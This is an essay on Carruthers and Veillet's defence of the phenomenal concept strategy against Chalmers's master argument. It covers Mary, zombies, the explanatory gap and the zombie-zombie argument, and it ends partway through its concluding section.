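# Carruthers and Veillet on the Phenomenal Concept Strategy

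## What phenomenal concepts are meant to explain

Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences that feel a certain way to the one who has them, such as a toothache or the sight of a red wall. Physicalism is the view that the physical facts make up or fix everything there is, including consciousness. Its opponents have well-known thought experiments against it, and since about 1990 many physicalists have answered them in the same general way. They say that people have a special set of concepts for thinking about their own experiences, and that the oddities of these "phenomenal concepts" produce the puzzles, so explaining them doesn't require anything non-physical about experience. Philosophers call this defence the phenomenal concept strategy, a name that comes from Daniel Stoljar.

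The philosophers Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2007), defended the phenomenal concept strategy against David Chalmers, the best-known critic of physicalism about consciousness. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2007), Chalmers argued that no account of phenomenal concepts can both explain the puzzles about consciousness and be explained physically itself. This section describes those puzzles first.

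### Mary, zombies and the explanatory gap

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument of 1982 concerns Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white screen. She knows every physical fact about colour vision. "Physical" is very broad here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Qualia* explains, it takes in the receptors and neurons, the causal relations between stimuli, brain processes and behaviour, and even the results of psychological experiments, so long as one can state them without words for how experiences feel. Then Mary leaves the room and sees something red. It seems obvious that she learns something, namely what seeing red is like. But she already had all the physical facts, so there must be facts that are not physical. (Jackson later gave the argument up.)

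A zombie, in this literature, is a physical and functional duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal consciousness. It complains of toothache and goes to the dentist, but it feels no pain. The claim is that zombies are conceivable, though hardly anyone thinks they exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zombies* explains that something is conceivable in this sense if it cannot be ruled out a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. This test is stricter than it may sound, because failing to see a contradiction does not show that there is none. Someone can understand circles without seeing that the ratio of circumference to diameter cannot be a fraction of whole numbers, but it would be a mistake to infer that the ratio could have been such a fraction. Inverted experience is a milder version of the same idea. The duplicate has experiences, but when it looks at a tomato it has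 the color experience you get from grass, while saying "red" just as you do.

The explanatory gap, which Joseph Levine described in 1983, is the apparent failure of any physical account to explain why an experience feels as it does. Loose bonds between molecules explain why a liquid flows, but no similar explanation seems available for the experience of red. Even with a complete account of the brain processes involved, one can still ask why they feel the way they do, or feel like anything.

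Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, puts all three puzzles into a common form. Let P be the conjunction of all microphysical truths, and let Q be some truth about experience, for instance that someone is conscious, or that Mary is having an experience of red. Each puzzle suggests that "if P, then Q" is not a priori. Mary knows P and reasons perfectly, but still cannot deduce Q. In the zombie scenario, P is true and Q is false. If Q doesn't follow from P, it is hard to see how P alone could explain Q.

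So far this is only an epistemic gap, a gap in what people can know or work out. To get from there to a conclusion about what exists takes a further step, which is easiest to see in the argument from zombies:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible: there could have been a world in which P was true and Q was false.
3. If such a world is possible, physicalism is false.
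4. Therefore physicalism is false.

Few people dispute premise 3. If the physical facts fix everything, then no world can match ours in all of P and differ from it in Q. To illustrate the view that they don't fix everything, Saul Kripke imagined God finishing the entire physical universe and still having work to do before anyone felt anything. The serious disagreement is over premises 1 and 2.

### Physicalists who accept the gap

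Type-A physicalists, as Chalmers calls them, reject premise 1. Daniel Dennett and David Lewis are standard examples. They hold that zombies turn out to be inconceivable once one thinks hard enough about what they would involve, and that Mary gains no new factual knowledge but at most an ability, such as the ability to recognise or imagine red. Chalmers objects that this denies something evident.

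The phenomenal concept strategy is meant for type-B physicalists, who accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. They hold that zombies are conceivable but impossible, and that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Helen Yetter-Chappell counts most physicalists as type-B, though she thinks they are wrong.

In some ordinary cases, a person gains knowledge without learning a new fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Qualia*, John is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John, so he doesn't know that *he* is in Amsterdam. When he finds out, he learns no further fact about anyone's location. Some necessary truths, moreover, could not have been discovered by reflection. Chemistry was needed to show that water is H2O, yet if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else. Type-B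 physicalists would like "if P, then Q" to be a necessary truth of this kind.

The comparison with water fails, however. According to Chalmers, someone who knew all of P could deduce that water is H2O by working out which stuff fills the lakes and behaves as water does. Nobody can make the parallel deduction for pain, so the type-B physicalist has to add the link between brain state and feeling as a primitive principle, which looks more like a basic law of nature than an identity. Kripke raised a related difficulty. It can seem that molecules might have moved rapidly without heat, and the usual explanation is that people confuse heat with the sensation of heat, which really could have been absent. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because the appearance of pain is itself pain.

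So type-B physicalists need to explain why this one case is so difficult. According to Pär Sundström's (2011) survey *Phenomenal concepts*, they concede that consciousness is exceptional among the things science has tried to reduce, but attribute this entirely to phenomenal concepts.

### Three accounts of phenomenal concepts

A phenomenal concept is one that a person uses to think about an experience through having it, as in "this feeling". In Sundström's example, I use one when I attend to a pain and think about how it feels. If I instead think "whatever is bothering Sarah must be unpleasant", my thought may also be about a pain, but I don't feel it myself and may not know that it is a pain.

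Brian Loar, Michael Tye and, in his earlier work, Carruthers take phenomenal concepts to be recognitional. A person applies a recognitional concept directly on meeting an instance, without relying on theory. In Chalmers's example, someone can recognize a kind of cactus as "one of those" without having any botanical concept of it. A phenomenal concept would be the same kind of capacity applied to one's own experiences.

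John Perry and John O'Dea think phenomenal concepts are closer to indexicals such as "I" and "now". You could know everything that ever happens, and when, and still not know what time it is *now*. Similarly, you could have a full description of the brain and still not know which of its states is *this* one.

David Papineau proposed in 2002 that a phenomenal concept contains an experience, much as quotation marks contain a word. The concept has the form "that state: ___", and an actual or imagined experience fills the blank. Papineau has since replaced this account with a different one.

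In an earlier paper, *Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences*, Carruthers calls a concept *purely* recognitional when having it requires only acquaintance with its instances and no other concept or belief, not even the concept of an experience. The concept red is recognitional, because people apply it on sight, but not purely so, because it is also linked to many of their other beliefs. They think of red as a feature of surfaces, and someone who discovers that the lamp has a red bulb will take back the judgement that the wall is red. Carruthers thinks that phenomenal concepts are purely recognitional, and that this is why I can suppose without contradiction that *this* type of state might have occurred in me with none of its usual causes and effects.

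Carruthers and Veillet describe such concepts as conceptually isolated, meaning that they have no a priori links to physical or functional concepts, or to representational concepts, which describe a mental state by what it represents. They find this isolation in the indexical and quotational accounts too. Phenomenal concepts can still have a priori links to one another. Carruthers allows in the earlier paper that someone who picks out *this* feeling can tell by reflection that it belongs to the wider class of feelings, rather as one can tell that red is a colour.

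### How isolation would produce the puzzles

Phenomenal concepts are meant to explain why I can conceive of a zombie duplicate of myself. The physical, functional and representational concepts I use to describe the duplicate all apply to it exactly as they apply to me. Because my phenomenal concepts are isolated from these, the description doesn't settle whether any phenomenal concept applies to the duplicate. I can therefore add "but it lacks this, and this", and reflection will never reveal a contradiction. To conceive of inverted experience, I instead add "it has that where I have this".

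The reasoning is the same whatever "this" refers to. If it refers to a brain state, my description of the duplicate includes that state under its physical name and excludes it under its phenomenal one. Such a duplicate is impossible, but I can't discover that by reasoning alone.

The explanatory gap arises in much the same way. A physical explanation of pain uses only physical and functional concepts, but I wanted to know why pain feels like *this*. Since the explanation entails nothing that contains my phenomenal concept, it will seem to leave something out even if it is complete and correct.

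Mary needs a phenomenal concept to know what seeing red is like. Carruthers and Veillet argue that no amount of physical knowledge could have given her this concept, because it is isolated. She acquires it after leaving her black-and-white room, and can then think something new and true, "so this is what red is like". In that sense she learns a new fact, but what makes the thought true may be a fact about brains that she had known for years in other terms.

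This explanation seems to need more than isolation, since the concept "now" is isolated from the language of physics, yet Mary could acquire it without leaving her room. Sundström argues that it also needs experience-dependence, the claim that one must have had an experience to have a phenomenal concept of it. The recognitional and quotational accounts can explain this dependence fairly naturally. But in 2009 Derek Ball and Tye, who had changed his mind, argued that Mary could acquire the relevant concepts from other speakers while still in the room, as people do with many concepts they only half understand. Torin Alter replied that she lacks mastery of the concepts, which is plausible but makes the physicalist's account of Mary more complicated than the one about zombies.

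Carruthers and Veillet think the reply needs only isolation to account for the gap, and Tye seems at one time to have agreed. Loar, Levine and Papineau all wanted something further, because isolation also occurs in cases that don't seem mysterious. If someone points at a glass of alcohol and says "this stuff is CH3CH2OH", the word "this" has no a priori connection with chemistry, yet the identity leaves no sense of mystery. Stoljar's work suggests another difficult case, the claim that "if something is a number, it is not an experience of red". If phenomenal concepts are as isolated from arithmetic as from neuroscience, it should seem that this claim could have been false, but it doesn't.

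One could reply to the alcohol case that the speaker also thinks of the stuff as clear, runny and flammable, and that chemistry explains those features, whereas "this feeling" comes with no such features for neuroscience to explain. That may be right, but it relies on more than isolation. Papineau (2019), a physicalist who helped to develop the strategy, goes further in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* and calls the conceptual gap a "highly implausible" account of why people find consciousness problematic. This probably does only limited damage to the reply about zombies. Premise 1 is only about what reasoning cannot rule out, and isolation between physical and phenomenal concepts seems to be enough for that, though it is harder to explain why the gap feels so deep.

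### What Carruthers and Veillet take for granted

One can characterize phenomenal concepts in the first person, by the feels they pick out ("concepts like the one I am using for *this*"), or in the third person, by their functional role alone. An example of the latter is "isolated recognitional concepts that people apply in the presence of certain perceptual states". This seems to contradict the claim that phenomenal concepts are isolated, because it ties them to functional concepts. Carruthers and Veillet answer that the characterization describes empirically how phenomenal concepts work and does not define them. A person can use a phenomenal concept without knowing any such description.

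The strategy explains puzzles about consciousness by appeal to concepts, so it would achieve little if concepts raised the same puzzles. Carruthers and Veillet therefore assume that intentional content, the fact that thoughts are about things, doesn't presuppose consciousness. They admit that this is controversial, but argue that cognitive scientists constantly use the notion of content without mentioning experience, and that Chalmers's argument doesn't rest on denying the assumption. The assumption is reasonable as common ground between the two sides, but less persuasive to a philosopher who believes that thoughts get their content from experience, and who will say that the same puzzle now arises about concepts.

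Carruthers and Veillet say that the strategy's aim is purely defensive. If the isolation of phenomenal concepts would make zombies conceivable whether or not they are possible, then their conceivability is poor evidence that they are possible, and premise 2 loses its support. Dualism could still be true. They reply that Stoljar mistook this aim when he read the strategy as an attempt to show that isolation makes the conditional from all physical truths to all truths about experience necessary, though not a priori. Showing that would amount to proving physicalism, but isolation could hardly show it, because two concepts might be isolated from each other precisely because they pick out different things. The positive case for physicalism needs a separate argument. As Sundström notes, it usually rests on the claims that some conscious states have physical effects and that every physical effect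 has a complete physical cause.

Carruthers and Veillet leave open which third-person account of phenomenal concepts is best. Their argument requires phenomenal concepts to have an isolated role, but it doesn't require any particular theory of what fills that role. It therefore doesn't depend on the recognitional account, which Carruthers later replaced. This generality also exposes their argument to Chalmers's dilemma, which applies to every version of the strategy.

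## Chalmers's dilemma and the reply that zombies know as much as we do

Accounts of phenomenal concepts differ, so Chalmers states his argument with a placeholder. Let C be the claim that people have the psychological features a given account treats as crucial, such as isolated recognitional concepts that they apply to their own perceptual states. Let E describe our epistemic situation regarding consciousness, which includes what Mary learns when she sees red. P is again the conjunction of all microphysical truths. A physicalist who relies on C has to show that C is true, that C explains E, and that physics explains C. Chalmers argues that no version of C can both explain E and have a physical explanation.

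The demand for a physical explanation of C is reasonable, though it may look excessive and some defenders of the strategy, including Loar, never say that they accept it. If physics couldn't explain the special features of phenomenal concepts, the explanatory gap would only have moved from experiences to concepts of experience. An opponent could then say that people have these concepts because they have non-physical experiences.

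### The master argument

The argument concerns explanations that make it transparent why a higher-level truth holds, given the lower-level ones. If I can conceive of the lower-level truths without the higher-level one, I don't have such an explanation. Type-B physicalists usually accept this link between conceivability and explanation because it makes no claim about what is possible. Some philosophers think that even the explanation of water by H2O isn't this transparent. Chalmers disagrees, and adds that anyone who is satisfied with less transparent explanations is unlikely to worry about the explanatory gap.

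The argument, which he calls a master argument because it applies to every version of the strategy, is a dilemma:

1. If P without C is conceivable, then physics does not explain C.
2. If P without C is not conceivable, then C does not explain E.
3. Therefore either physics does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

Premise 1 repeats the reasoning that led to the original explanatory gap, with C in place of a truth about experience. Premise 2 depends on zombies, which share all of P with us. If P without C is inconceivable, then any zombie we conceive of has C. But Chalmers claims that zombies are not in our epistemic situation, E. If he is right, we can conceive of C without E, so C doesn't explain E.

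Chalmers thinks we can't conclude that zombies lack C just because they have no experiences to form concepts of. A physicalist can describe the relevant concepts neutrally, by the circumstances in which people use them and their links to perception and introspection. Chalmers calls concepts described this way "quasi-phenomenal", and a zombie might well have them.

Chalmers defines a thinker's epistemic situation as the truth-values of the thinker's beliefs and their epistemic status, meaning whether they are justified and whether they are substantive or trivial. Two thinkers share an epistemic situation when their corresponding beliefs match in all these respects. Beliefs correspond, roughly, when the two thinkers would express them in the same words, even if their contents differ. He also assumes that zombies have beliefs, which he regards as a concession. If they had none, they would presumably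 have no concepts either, and physics would not explain C.

### Thick and thin accounts

According to Chalmers, every account of phenomenal concepts is either "thick" or "thin". A thick account includes a feature that zombies lack, such as direct acquaintance with the nature of an experience. Such an account may explain what Mary learns, but physics doesn't explain that feature. A thin account uses only what physics can explain, and zombies have all of that too.

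The quotational account can be thin or thick. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can embed a neural state N in a more complex representation, "that state: N". The system could presumably register that it is in *that* state. Now replace N with a different state M, perhaps a silicon one, that does the same job. Chalmers sees no reason to expect any change in what the system knows, so it never knew what N was like in itself. If the engineer had embedded a conscious experience instead of N, the system might know what the experience was like, but only because the design presupposed consciousness. Chalmers thinks that the recognitional account can also be thin or thick, and that Loar's version is thick.

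Chalmers considers the indexical account inadequate. If I don't know what time it is now, my ignorance depends on my position in time, and someone who surveys all of history from outside cannot share that ignorance. But someone with a complete physical description of Mary might still not know what seeing a tomato is like for her. So when Mary first sees one, she seems to learn more than "I am in this state now".

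Chalmers thinks a type-B physicalist does best to accept a thick account and admit the new gap. Physicalism could still be true, but phenomenal concepts would no longer give a reason to resist the zombie argument. In later slides, *Reflections on Phenomenal Concepts*, he still holds that materialists cannot explain our substantial knowledge of consciousness, and that explaining it requires an irreducible relation of awareness.

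A physicalist could instead keep a thin account and use it to explain only why we can't infer beliefs about experience from beliefs about the physical world. Chalmers grants that a zombie's beliefs would be isolated from one another just as ours are. This is a large concession to Carruthers and Veillet, who claim to need only conceptual isolation. But Chalmers denies that this is enough, because the arguments against physicalism start from knowledge and not just from belief. Mary comes to know something true, and I can conceive of a creature that lacks states I really have.

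### The charge of equivocation

Carruthers and Veillet first object that the argument uses "phenomenal concept" in two senses. In their summary, it starts from an apparent truism, that either we can conceive of Chalmers's zombie twin lacking phenomenal concepts or we can't. This is a truism only if the phrase keeps the same meaning throughout. They say Chalmers needs the first-person sense to conclude that physics can't explain phenomenal concepts, because a zombie has no feelings that such concepts could pick out. But he needs the third-person sense to conclude that phenomenal concepts can't explain our epistemic situation, because a zombie does have concepts with the right functional role.

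The charge applies to their summary better than to Chalmers's own text. He considers one candidate for C at a time, and stipulates that both C and E are in neutral terms. For any fixed C, P without C is either conceivable or not, and no word has to change its meaning. In any case, Carruthers and Veillet don't rest their defence on this objection. They repair the argument themselves:

- 1*. One can characterize phenomenal concepts either in first-person terms or in third-person terms.
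- 2a. If one uses first-person terms, we can conceive of Zombie Chalmers without phenomenal concepts.
- 2b. If we can conceive of this, a new explanatory gap opens and phenomenal concepts are physically inexplicable.
- 3a. If one uses third-person terms, we can't conceive of Zombie Chalmers without phenomenal concepts.
- 3b. If we can't conceive of this, phenomenal concepts can't explain the explanatory gap.
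- 4. Therefore phenomenal concepts don't help the physicalist on either characterization.

Carruthers and Veillet concede 2a and 2b for the sake of argument, though they say in a footnote that they would dispute the new gap. They also accept 3a, because Zombie Chalmers is a functional duplicate of Chalmers and must have concepts with the same roles. They reject 3b. They agree that if zombies had these concepts but were not in our epistemic situation, the concepts couldn't explain that situation, but they think zombies *are* in our epistemic situation.

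### Mary and Zombie Mary

Their model is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Only sophisticated laboratory tests can tell the two apart. When Oscar, on Earth, says "water is refreshing", he is talking about H2O. His duplicate on Twin Earth uses the same words to talk about XYZ, or "twater". Their beliefs differ in content, but both beliefs are true and both men have the same sort of grounds for them, so they share an epistemic situation.

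Chalmers himself uses twater to explain what a defender of this view would have to say about zombies. A zombie would have "schmenomenal" states, which play the role in its life that phenomenal states play in ours but have no feel. Physicalists think that some of my brain states are my feelings, and my zombie twin has exactly the same brain states, so it may be unclear how a physicalist can distinguish phenomenal from schmenomenal states. Chalmers answers that the discussion is about what we can conceive, and type-B physicalists agree that we can conceive of the brain state without the feeling. Alternatively, we can imagine a zombie with silicon chips for neurons, whose states really are different from ours.

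Suppose Mary and Zombie Mary leave their black-and-white rooms and look at a tomato. The tomato causes a new perceptual state in each of them, and each forms an isolated recognitional concept for that state. Each says, "So this is what seeing red is like." Mary's "this" refers to a phenomenal state and Zombie Mary's to a schmenomenal state, but each is in the state she refers to, so both speak truly. Because the new concepts are isolated, neither woman could have deduced her new belief from physics. Both arrived at their beliefs by the same process, which is equally reliable in each. On this reading, the two women match in every respect that Chalmers's definition mentions.

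Carruthers and Veillet conclude that Mary and Zombie Mary gain the same amount of knowledge about different things. They offer this as a way out of Chalmers's choice between deflating Mary's knowledge until it is no better than Zombie Mary's and inflating Zombie Mary's until it is as good as Mary's. But their conclusion is the inflationary option, which Chalmers describes as the view that Zombie Mary gains substantive knowledge of schmenomenal states, analogous to Mary's knowledge of phenomenal ones. They therefore need to answer his objections to it.

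### What we conceive of when we conceive of zombies

Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. The zombie realist says that phenomenal consciousness exists and that no functional definition captures it, while the zombie eliminativist says that it doesn't exist. If two people had this argument in our world, type-B physicalists and dualists would both side with the realist. Chalmers thinks the eliminativist would be right in the zombie world. Carruthers and Veillet reply that the zombies are talking about schmenomenal consciousness, which they have, rather than phenomenal consciousness, so the zombie realist may well be right too.

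Chalmers admits that it is hard to say what a zombie's words mean, so he also relies on Mary. Zombie Mary may gain the ability to sort things by colour and the knowledge that she is in *this* state, but he thinks there is nothing further for her to learn, since for her "all is dark inside". He compares her to the Yogis that Katalin Balog invented in 1999, conscious people who can directly recognise some of their brain states even though those states have no feel. Chalmers says that a Yogi who enters a new state of this kind learns only that this sort of state is this sort of state. If she calls it a "flurg", she will take a flurg to be whatever brain state normally triggers her flurg judgements. Once she has identified that state, she will have no more questions about flurgs, whereas we still have questions about the experience of red after finding out which brain state triggers our judgements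 about it.

This comparison seems less damaging than it did at first. A concept that means "whatever triggers these judgements" has an a priori link to a functional description, so it isn't isolated. Carruthers and Veillet attribute isolated concepts to zombies, and a zombie with such a concept could still ask what *this* is after learning everything about its neural cause.

Chalmers's more direct objection is that when we conceive of a zombie, we imagine a creature whose inner life is much poorer than ours, and which therefore has much less to know about itself. A creature with schmenomenal knowledge doesn't fit this description, because its inner life is as rich as ours but different in character. Carruthers and Veillet answer that their zombies are still in a dreadful situation, because nothing they have feels like anything, although they have something *epistemically* as good as consciousness.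 They argue that this lack of feeling is enough to explain the intuition that zombies are missing something.

That may explain the intuition, but Carruthers and Veillet don't directly address a further point Chalmers makes. He allows that a zombie with schmenomenal knowledge might be conceivable, but he needs only the claim that a zombie *without* such knowledge is conceivable too. To deny this, Carruthers and Veillet would have to hold that the physical and functional facts settle a priori what a zombie's concepts refer to and whether its beliefs amount to knowledge. Some defenders of the strategy also see a difficulty here. In *Leaving the Dream Behind*, Murillo-Lara (2023) worries that an appeal to schmenomenal states could leave the master argument untouched, because it doesn't substantially explain how consciousness itself bears on our epistemic situation.

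The natural way to show that a zombie's beliefs are true is to appeal to a theory on which a recognitional concept refers to the states that cause people to apply it. Chalmers replies that this begs the question. He takes Mary's case to show that consciousness affects what thoughts are about and whether they count as knowledge, so he thinks a purely functional theory of content or knowledge would be incomplete. Carruthers and Veillet had treated it as common ground that content doesn't presuppose consciousness, but Chalmers apparently doesn't accept this for thoughts about experience.

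Carruthers and Veillet argue that a zombie's concepts would refer to something. The alternative is that zombies are like the inhabitants of Dry Earth, who have the illusion that there is water around them and whose word "water" refers to nothing. A defender of this alternative has to explain how a concept could fail to refer to the very states that prompt its use. The concept might include a commitment that its referent is not physical or functional, as Chalmers suggested in 1996, but then it would not be isolated. Or an experience could be part of the concept's content, as he proposed in 2003. Carruthers and Veillet object that he developed this proposal by assuming that experience is irreducible, which the argument from zombies is supposed to establish.

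### Feels as modes of presentation

Carruthers and Veillet also raise an objection on Chalmers's behalf, which seems to me the most serious one they consider. Oscar and his twin use the word "water" in similar ways, and the two liquids also look and taste the same to them. Philosophers call the way something appears to a thinker its mode of presentation, and H2O and XYZ can share one. A feel, however, is its own mode of presentation, which was Kripke's point about pain. A schmenomenal state has no feel, so it can't appear to Zombie Mary the way the experience of red appears to Mary. Their concepts have the same role but their judgements have different grounds, so the comparison with Twin Earth fails.

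Carruthers and Veillet answer that 3b concerns phenomenal concepts in the third-person sense. In that sense, the mode of presentation is a perceptual state with a certain representational content, and the two women share it. Anyone who mentions the feel has gone back to the first-person sense.

Chalmers could reply that he is describing Mary's situation, not defining her concept. Mary applies her concept in the presence of *this*, and Zombie Mary doesn't. Carruthers and Veillet think this reply begs the question. If E includes the fact that Mary has conscious experiences, then C can't explain E without explaining consciousness, which they never set out to do. They take "our epistemic situation" to be a label for the puzzles, such as the conceivability of zombies and the apparent gap.

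They are right if Chalmers includes the feel in E. *Having It Both Ways*, a later defence of the strategy, explains why. If E mentions phenomenal states and C doesn't, C can explain E only if physical truths entail truths about experience a priori, and type-B physicalists deny this from the start. But in a 2010 version of the argument, Chalmers says that E must be described in neutral terms. *Having It Both Ways* infers that zombies must then share E, because they lack only consciousness, but this doesn't follow. "Zombie Mary's belief is false" is a neutral description, even if the belief is false because she has no feelings. So describing E in neutral terms leaves open whether her belief is true.

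Carruthers and Veillet also accuse Chalmers of begging the question just by assuming that some of a zombie's beliefs differ in truth-value from ours. They think such a difference is possible only if dualism is true, in which case "Phenomenal states aren't physical" would be true when Chalmers says it and false when his zombie twin says it. This accusation is weaker, because Chalmers claims only that a zombie with false beliefs is conceivable, and that doesn't presuppose dualism.

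Carruthers and Veillet would beg the question if they used a functional theory of reference to prove that a zombie's beliefs must be true. They say they can't be guilty of this because their aim is purely defensive. This reply is fair up to a point, since Chalmers has to establish that a zombie without our kind of knowledge is conceivable, while they only have to give us reason to doubt it. But many people share the intuition he appeals to, and an alternative reading of what zombies mean probably won't change their minds. Carruthers and Veillet's zombie-zombie argument therefore starts instead from what would explain a zombie's own puzzlement about consciousness.

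## The zombie-zombie argument and its critics

Zombie Chalmers does everything that Chalmers does, so he too writes papers arguing that zombies are conceivable and that physics can't explain consciousness. He has no feelings, so feelings can't be what leads him to these views. Carruthers and Veillet think that his isolated concepts lead him to them, and that the same explanation should serve for Chalmers himself. Their argument runs as follows:

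1. Zombie Chalmers is a functional duplicate of Chalmers, so he has isolated concepts that he applies directly to his own perceptual states.
2. Because these concepts are isolated, he can think that someone might match him physically, functionally and representationally and yet lack *this*, and no amount of reasoning will show him a contradiction. For the same reason, he will think that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, and that there is an explanatory gap.
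3. Feels don't explain why he thinks these things, since he has none. The isolation of his concepts does.
4. Chalmers's concepts are isolated in the same way, and for everything that Chalmers thinks about consciousness, Zombie Chalmers thinks something parallel.
5. So the isolation of Chalmers's concepts, and not the presence of feels, explains why Chalmers finds zombies conceivable and believes in an explanatory gap.

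The name "zombie-zombie argument" comes from the creature that Zombie Chalmers imagines in step 2, a zombie version of himself.

| | What states he has | What he says | What explains his saying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Perceptual states that have a feel | "Someone could be just like me physically and lack *this*" | Isolated concepts, if the argument works; a dualist would add feels |
| Zombie Chalmers | Schmenomenal states, which do the same job but have no feel | The same words, about a schmenomenal state | Isolated concepts, since he has no feels |
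| Zombie-Zombie Chalmers | As Zombie Chalmers imagines him, the same physical and functional states, but no schmenomenal ones | The same words | Isolated concepts again |

Chalmers may protest that this leaves out something crucial, because he bases his judgements on states like *this* and a zombie doesn't. But Zombie Chalmers would make the same protest about Zombie-Zombie Chalmers, whether or not anything had been left out, so the protest is weak evidence that something has been. Carruthers and Veillet conclude that the burden of proof now falls on the opponents of physicalism.

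### Balog's earlier argument and Dry Earth

Katalin Balog, who invented the Yogis, published a similar argument in 1999. Chalmers summarises it on a web page of responses to his critics. A zombie could argue, as Chalmers does, from the conceivability of zombies to the falsity of physicalism. The zombie's premises would be true but its conclusion false, because physicalism is true in a zombie world. Balog infers that the reasoning is invalid, and blames the step from conceivability to possibility.

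Zombie-Zombie Chalmers shows how that step could fail. If Zombie Chalmers's "this" refers to one of his physical states, then nobody could share all his physical states and lack *this*. In that case, he has conceived of something impossible and can't discover his mistake by reasoning. Balog uses such a case to deny that conceivability is a guide to possibility, whereas Carruthers and Veillet use it to find out what makes zombies seem conceivable.

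This difference in aim affects how one can answer them. The answers on Chalmers's behalf come from his other texts. Against Balog, Chalmers objects that not all of the zombie's premises are true, because a zombie who says "I am conscious" is wrong, just as he thinks the zombie realist is wrong.

Carruthers and Veillet expect the same objection. They think Chalmers is likely to develop it through a comparison with Dry Earth, arguing that a zombie's phenomenal concepts refer to nothing, just as the word "water" refers to nothing there. They first reply by rejecting the comparison, arguing that a recognitional concept must surely refer to the states that prompt its use.

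Their second reply accepts the comparison. Little John is good because he believes Santa gives presents only to good children. His concept of Santa refers to nothing, but it still helps explain his behavior. Similarly, even if Zombie Chalmers's concepts are empty, something has to explain his reasoning. Feels can't, but the isolation of his concepts still can. So this argument, unlike Balog's, doesn't require anything the zombie says to be true.

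The second reply has a drawback, however. If the zombie's concepts are empty, then, as Carruthers and Veillet put it, he *mistakenly* thinks he can conceive of a zombie version of himself. Isolation then explains why someone holds a false belief about what is conceivable, whereas Chalmers's belief is supposed to be true.

### Explaining a belief and explaining knowledge

Chalmers discusses a physicalist who uses phenomenal concepts only to explain why people *believe* in an epistemic gap. He finds this interesting, but thinks it suits a type-A physicalist, who denies the gap and therefore has to explain why so many people believe in it. A type-B physicalist agrees with the dualist that Mary gains knowledge and that zombies are conceivable. Explaining why people believe these things doesn't explain how they can be true if physicalism is true, and it doesn't challenge the inference from them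 to dualism.

A physicalist might add a functional theory of reference and knowledge to explain why the beliefs are true. Chalmers replies that his dilemma also applies to this larger theory, which will either cover zombies too or appeal to something that physics can't explain.

A critic can turn the Santa example against Carruthers and Veillet. Suppose that John has a twin in a world where Santa exists, and that the twin once caught Santa coming down the chimney. The same belief explains why both boys are good, and the explanation needn't appeal to Santa's existence. But the twin *knows* that Santa exists, and nobody could explain how he knows it without appealing to Santa's existence. In the same way, isolated concepts might explain everything that Chalmers and his zombie twin say, while Chalmers knows something that the zombie doesn't. However, meeting Santa left physical traces in the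 twin's brain, whereas Chalmers and Zombie Chalmers have identical brains, so Chalmers's extra knowledge would have to leave no physical trace at all. Many physicalists will find that incredible, but the zombie-zombie argument doesn't rule it out.

The objection is more serious for Mary than for zombies. Isolation can explain why zombies are conceivable, not just why people think they are, because conceivability depends only on what reasoning can rule out. As Chalmers insists, the zombie argument also requires that I have the states I imagine my duplicate lacking, but type-B physicalists have never denied this, and it isn't clear why phenomenal concepts should have to explain it. In Mary's case, however, they have to explain a piece of knowledge.

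### What parity of explanation supports

Carruthers and Veillet say that Chalmers's phenomenal states play no role in explaining how he can conceive of zombies. A physicalist shouldn't accept this as it stands, because if phenomenal states are brain states, they help cause what Chalmers thinks and says, and they prompt him to apply his phenomenal concepts. The parallel with Zombie Chalmers supports only the narrower claim that one can explain Chalmers's judgements without mentioning how those states feel.

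Some dualists already accept the narrower claim. If every physical event has a complete physical cause, then non-physical feels aren't needed to explain the movements of Chalmers's lips, whether or not his concepts are isolated. This is awkward for dualists, because if consciousness does nothing to produce their beliefs about it, it seems a coincidence that those beliefs are true. According to Papineau, Chalmers now acknowledges the problem. But dualism has long faced this difficulty, and the zombie-zombie argument makes it vivid without adding much to it.

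The parallel also doesn't show that *isolation* explains the judgements. Zombie Chalmers shares all of Chalmers's functional organisation, so any functional explanation of why Chalmers is puzzled applies equally well to the zombie. Carruthers and Veillet say that only isolation can truly explain the zombie's reasoning, but they don't compare it with other explanations.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) gave the name "meta-problem" to the problem of explaining why we think consciousness poses a hard problem, and listed about a dozen possible solutions. Papineau reports that Chalmers favors the idea that our introspective models represent perception as relating us directly to primitive properties. The conceptual gap isn't on the list, which surprises Papineau because Chalmers had traced the explanatory gap to it for over twenty years. But Papineau thinks Chalmers was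 right to leave it out.

Papineau doubts that the conceptual gap explains why people find consciousness puzzling. Many other facts also seem impossible to derive a priori from physics, yet they don't perplex anyone in the same way. Some philosophers answer that those facts can be derived after all, and that only consciousness can't. But if philosophers can't agree on whether consciousness is special in this respect, ordinary people's puzzlement is unlikely to come from noticing that it is. Papineau thinks that people start with a brute intuition that the mind is distinct from the brain. They ask how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness, as fire gives rise to smoke, though nobody would say that H2O gives rise to water. Levine, who originally traced the puzzlement to the conceptual gap, later agreed that it comes from intuitive dualism.

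None of this undermines the narrower claim that isolation makes zombies conceivable, and Papineau himself accepts that phenomenal facts may well be impossible to derive from physical ones. Carruthers and Veillet could use the brute intuition he describes for their defensive purpose nearly as well as they use isolation, since Zombie Chalmers would have it too.

### The weaker and the stronger conclusion

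Carruthers and Veillet end by distinguishing two conclusions. The weaker is that the arguments from zombies and the explanatory gap no longer support dualism or the existence of qualia, which in this debate are properties of experience that no physical, functional or representational account captures. Everyone can agree that people can form isolated concepts of their experiences. If these concepts can fully explain the thought experiments, then the thought experiments give no reason to believe the dualist's further claim that our phenomenal concepts also pick out irreducible properties, though that claim may be true.

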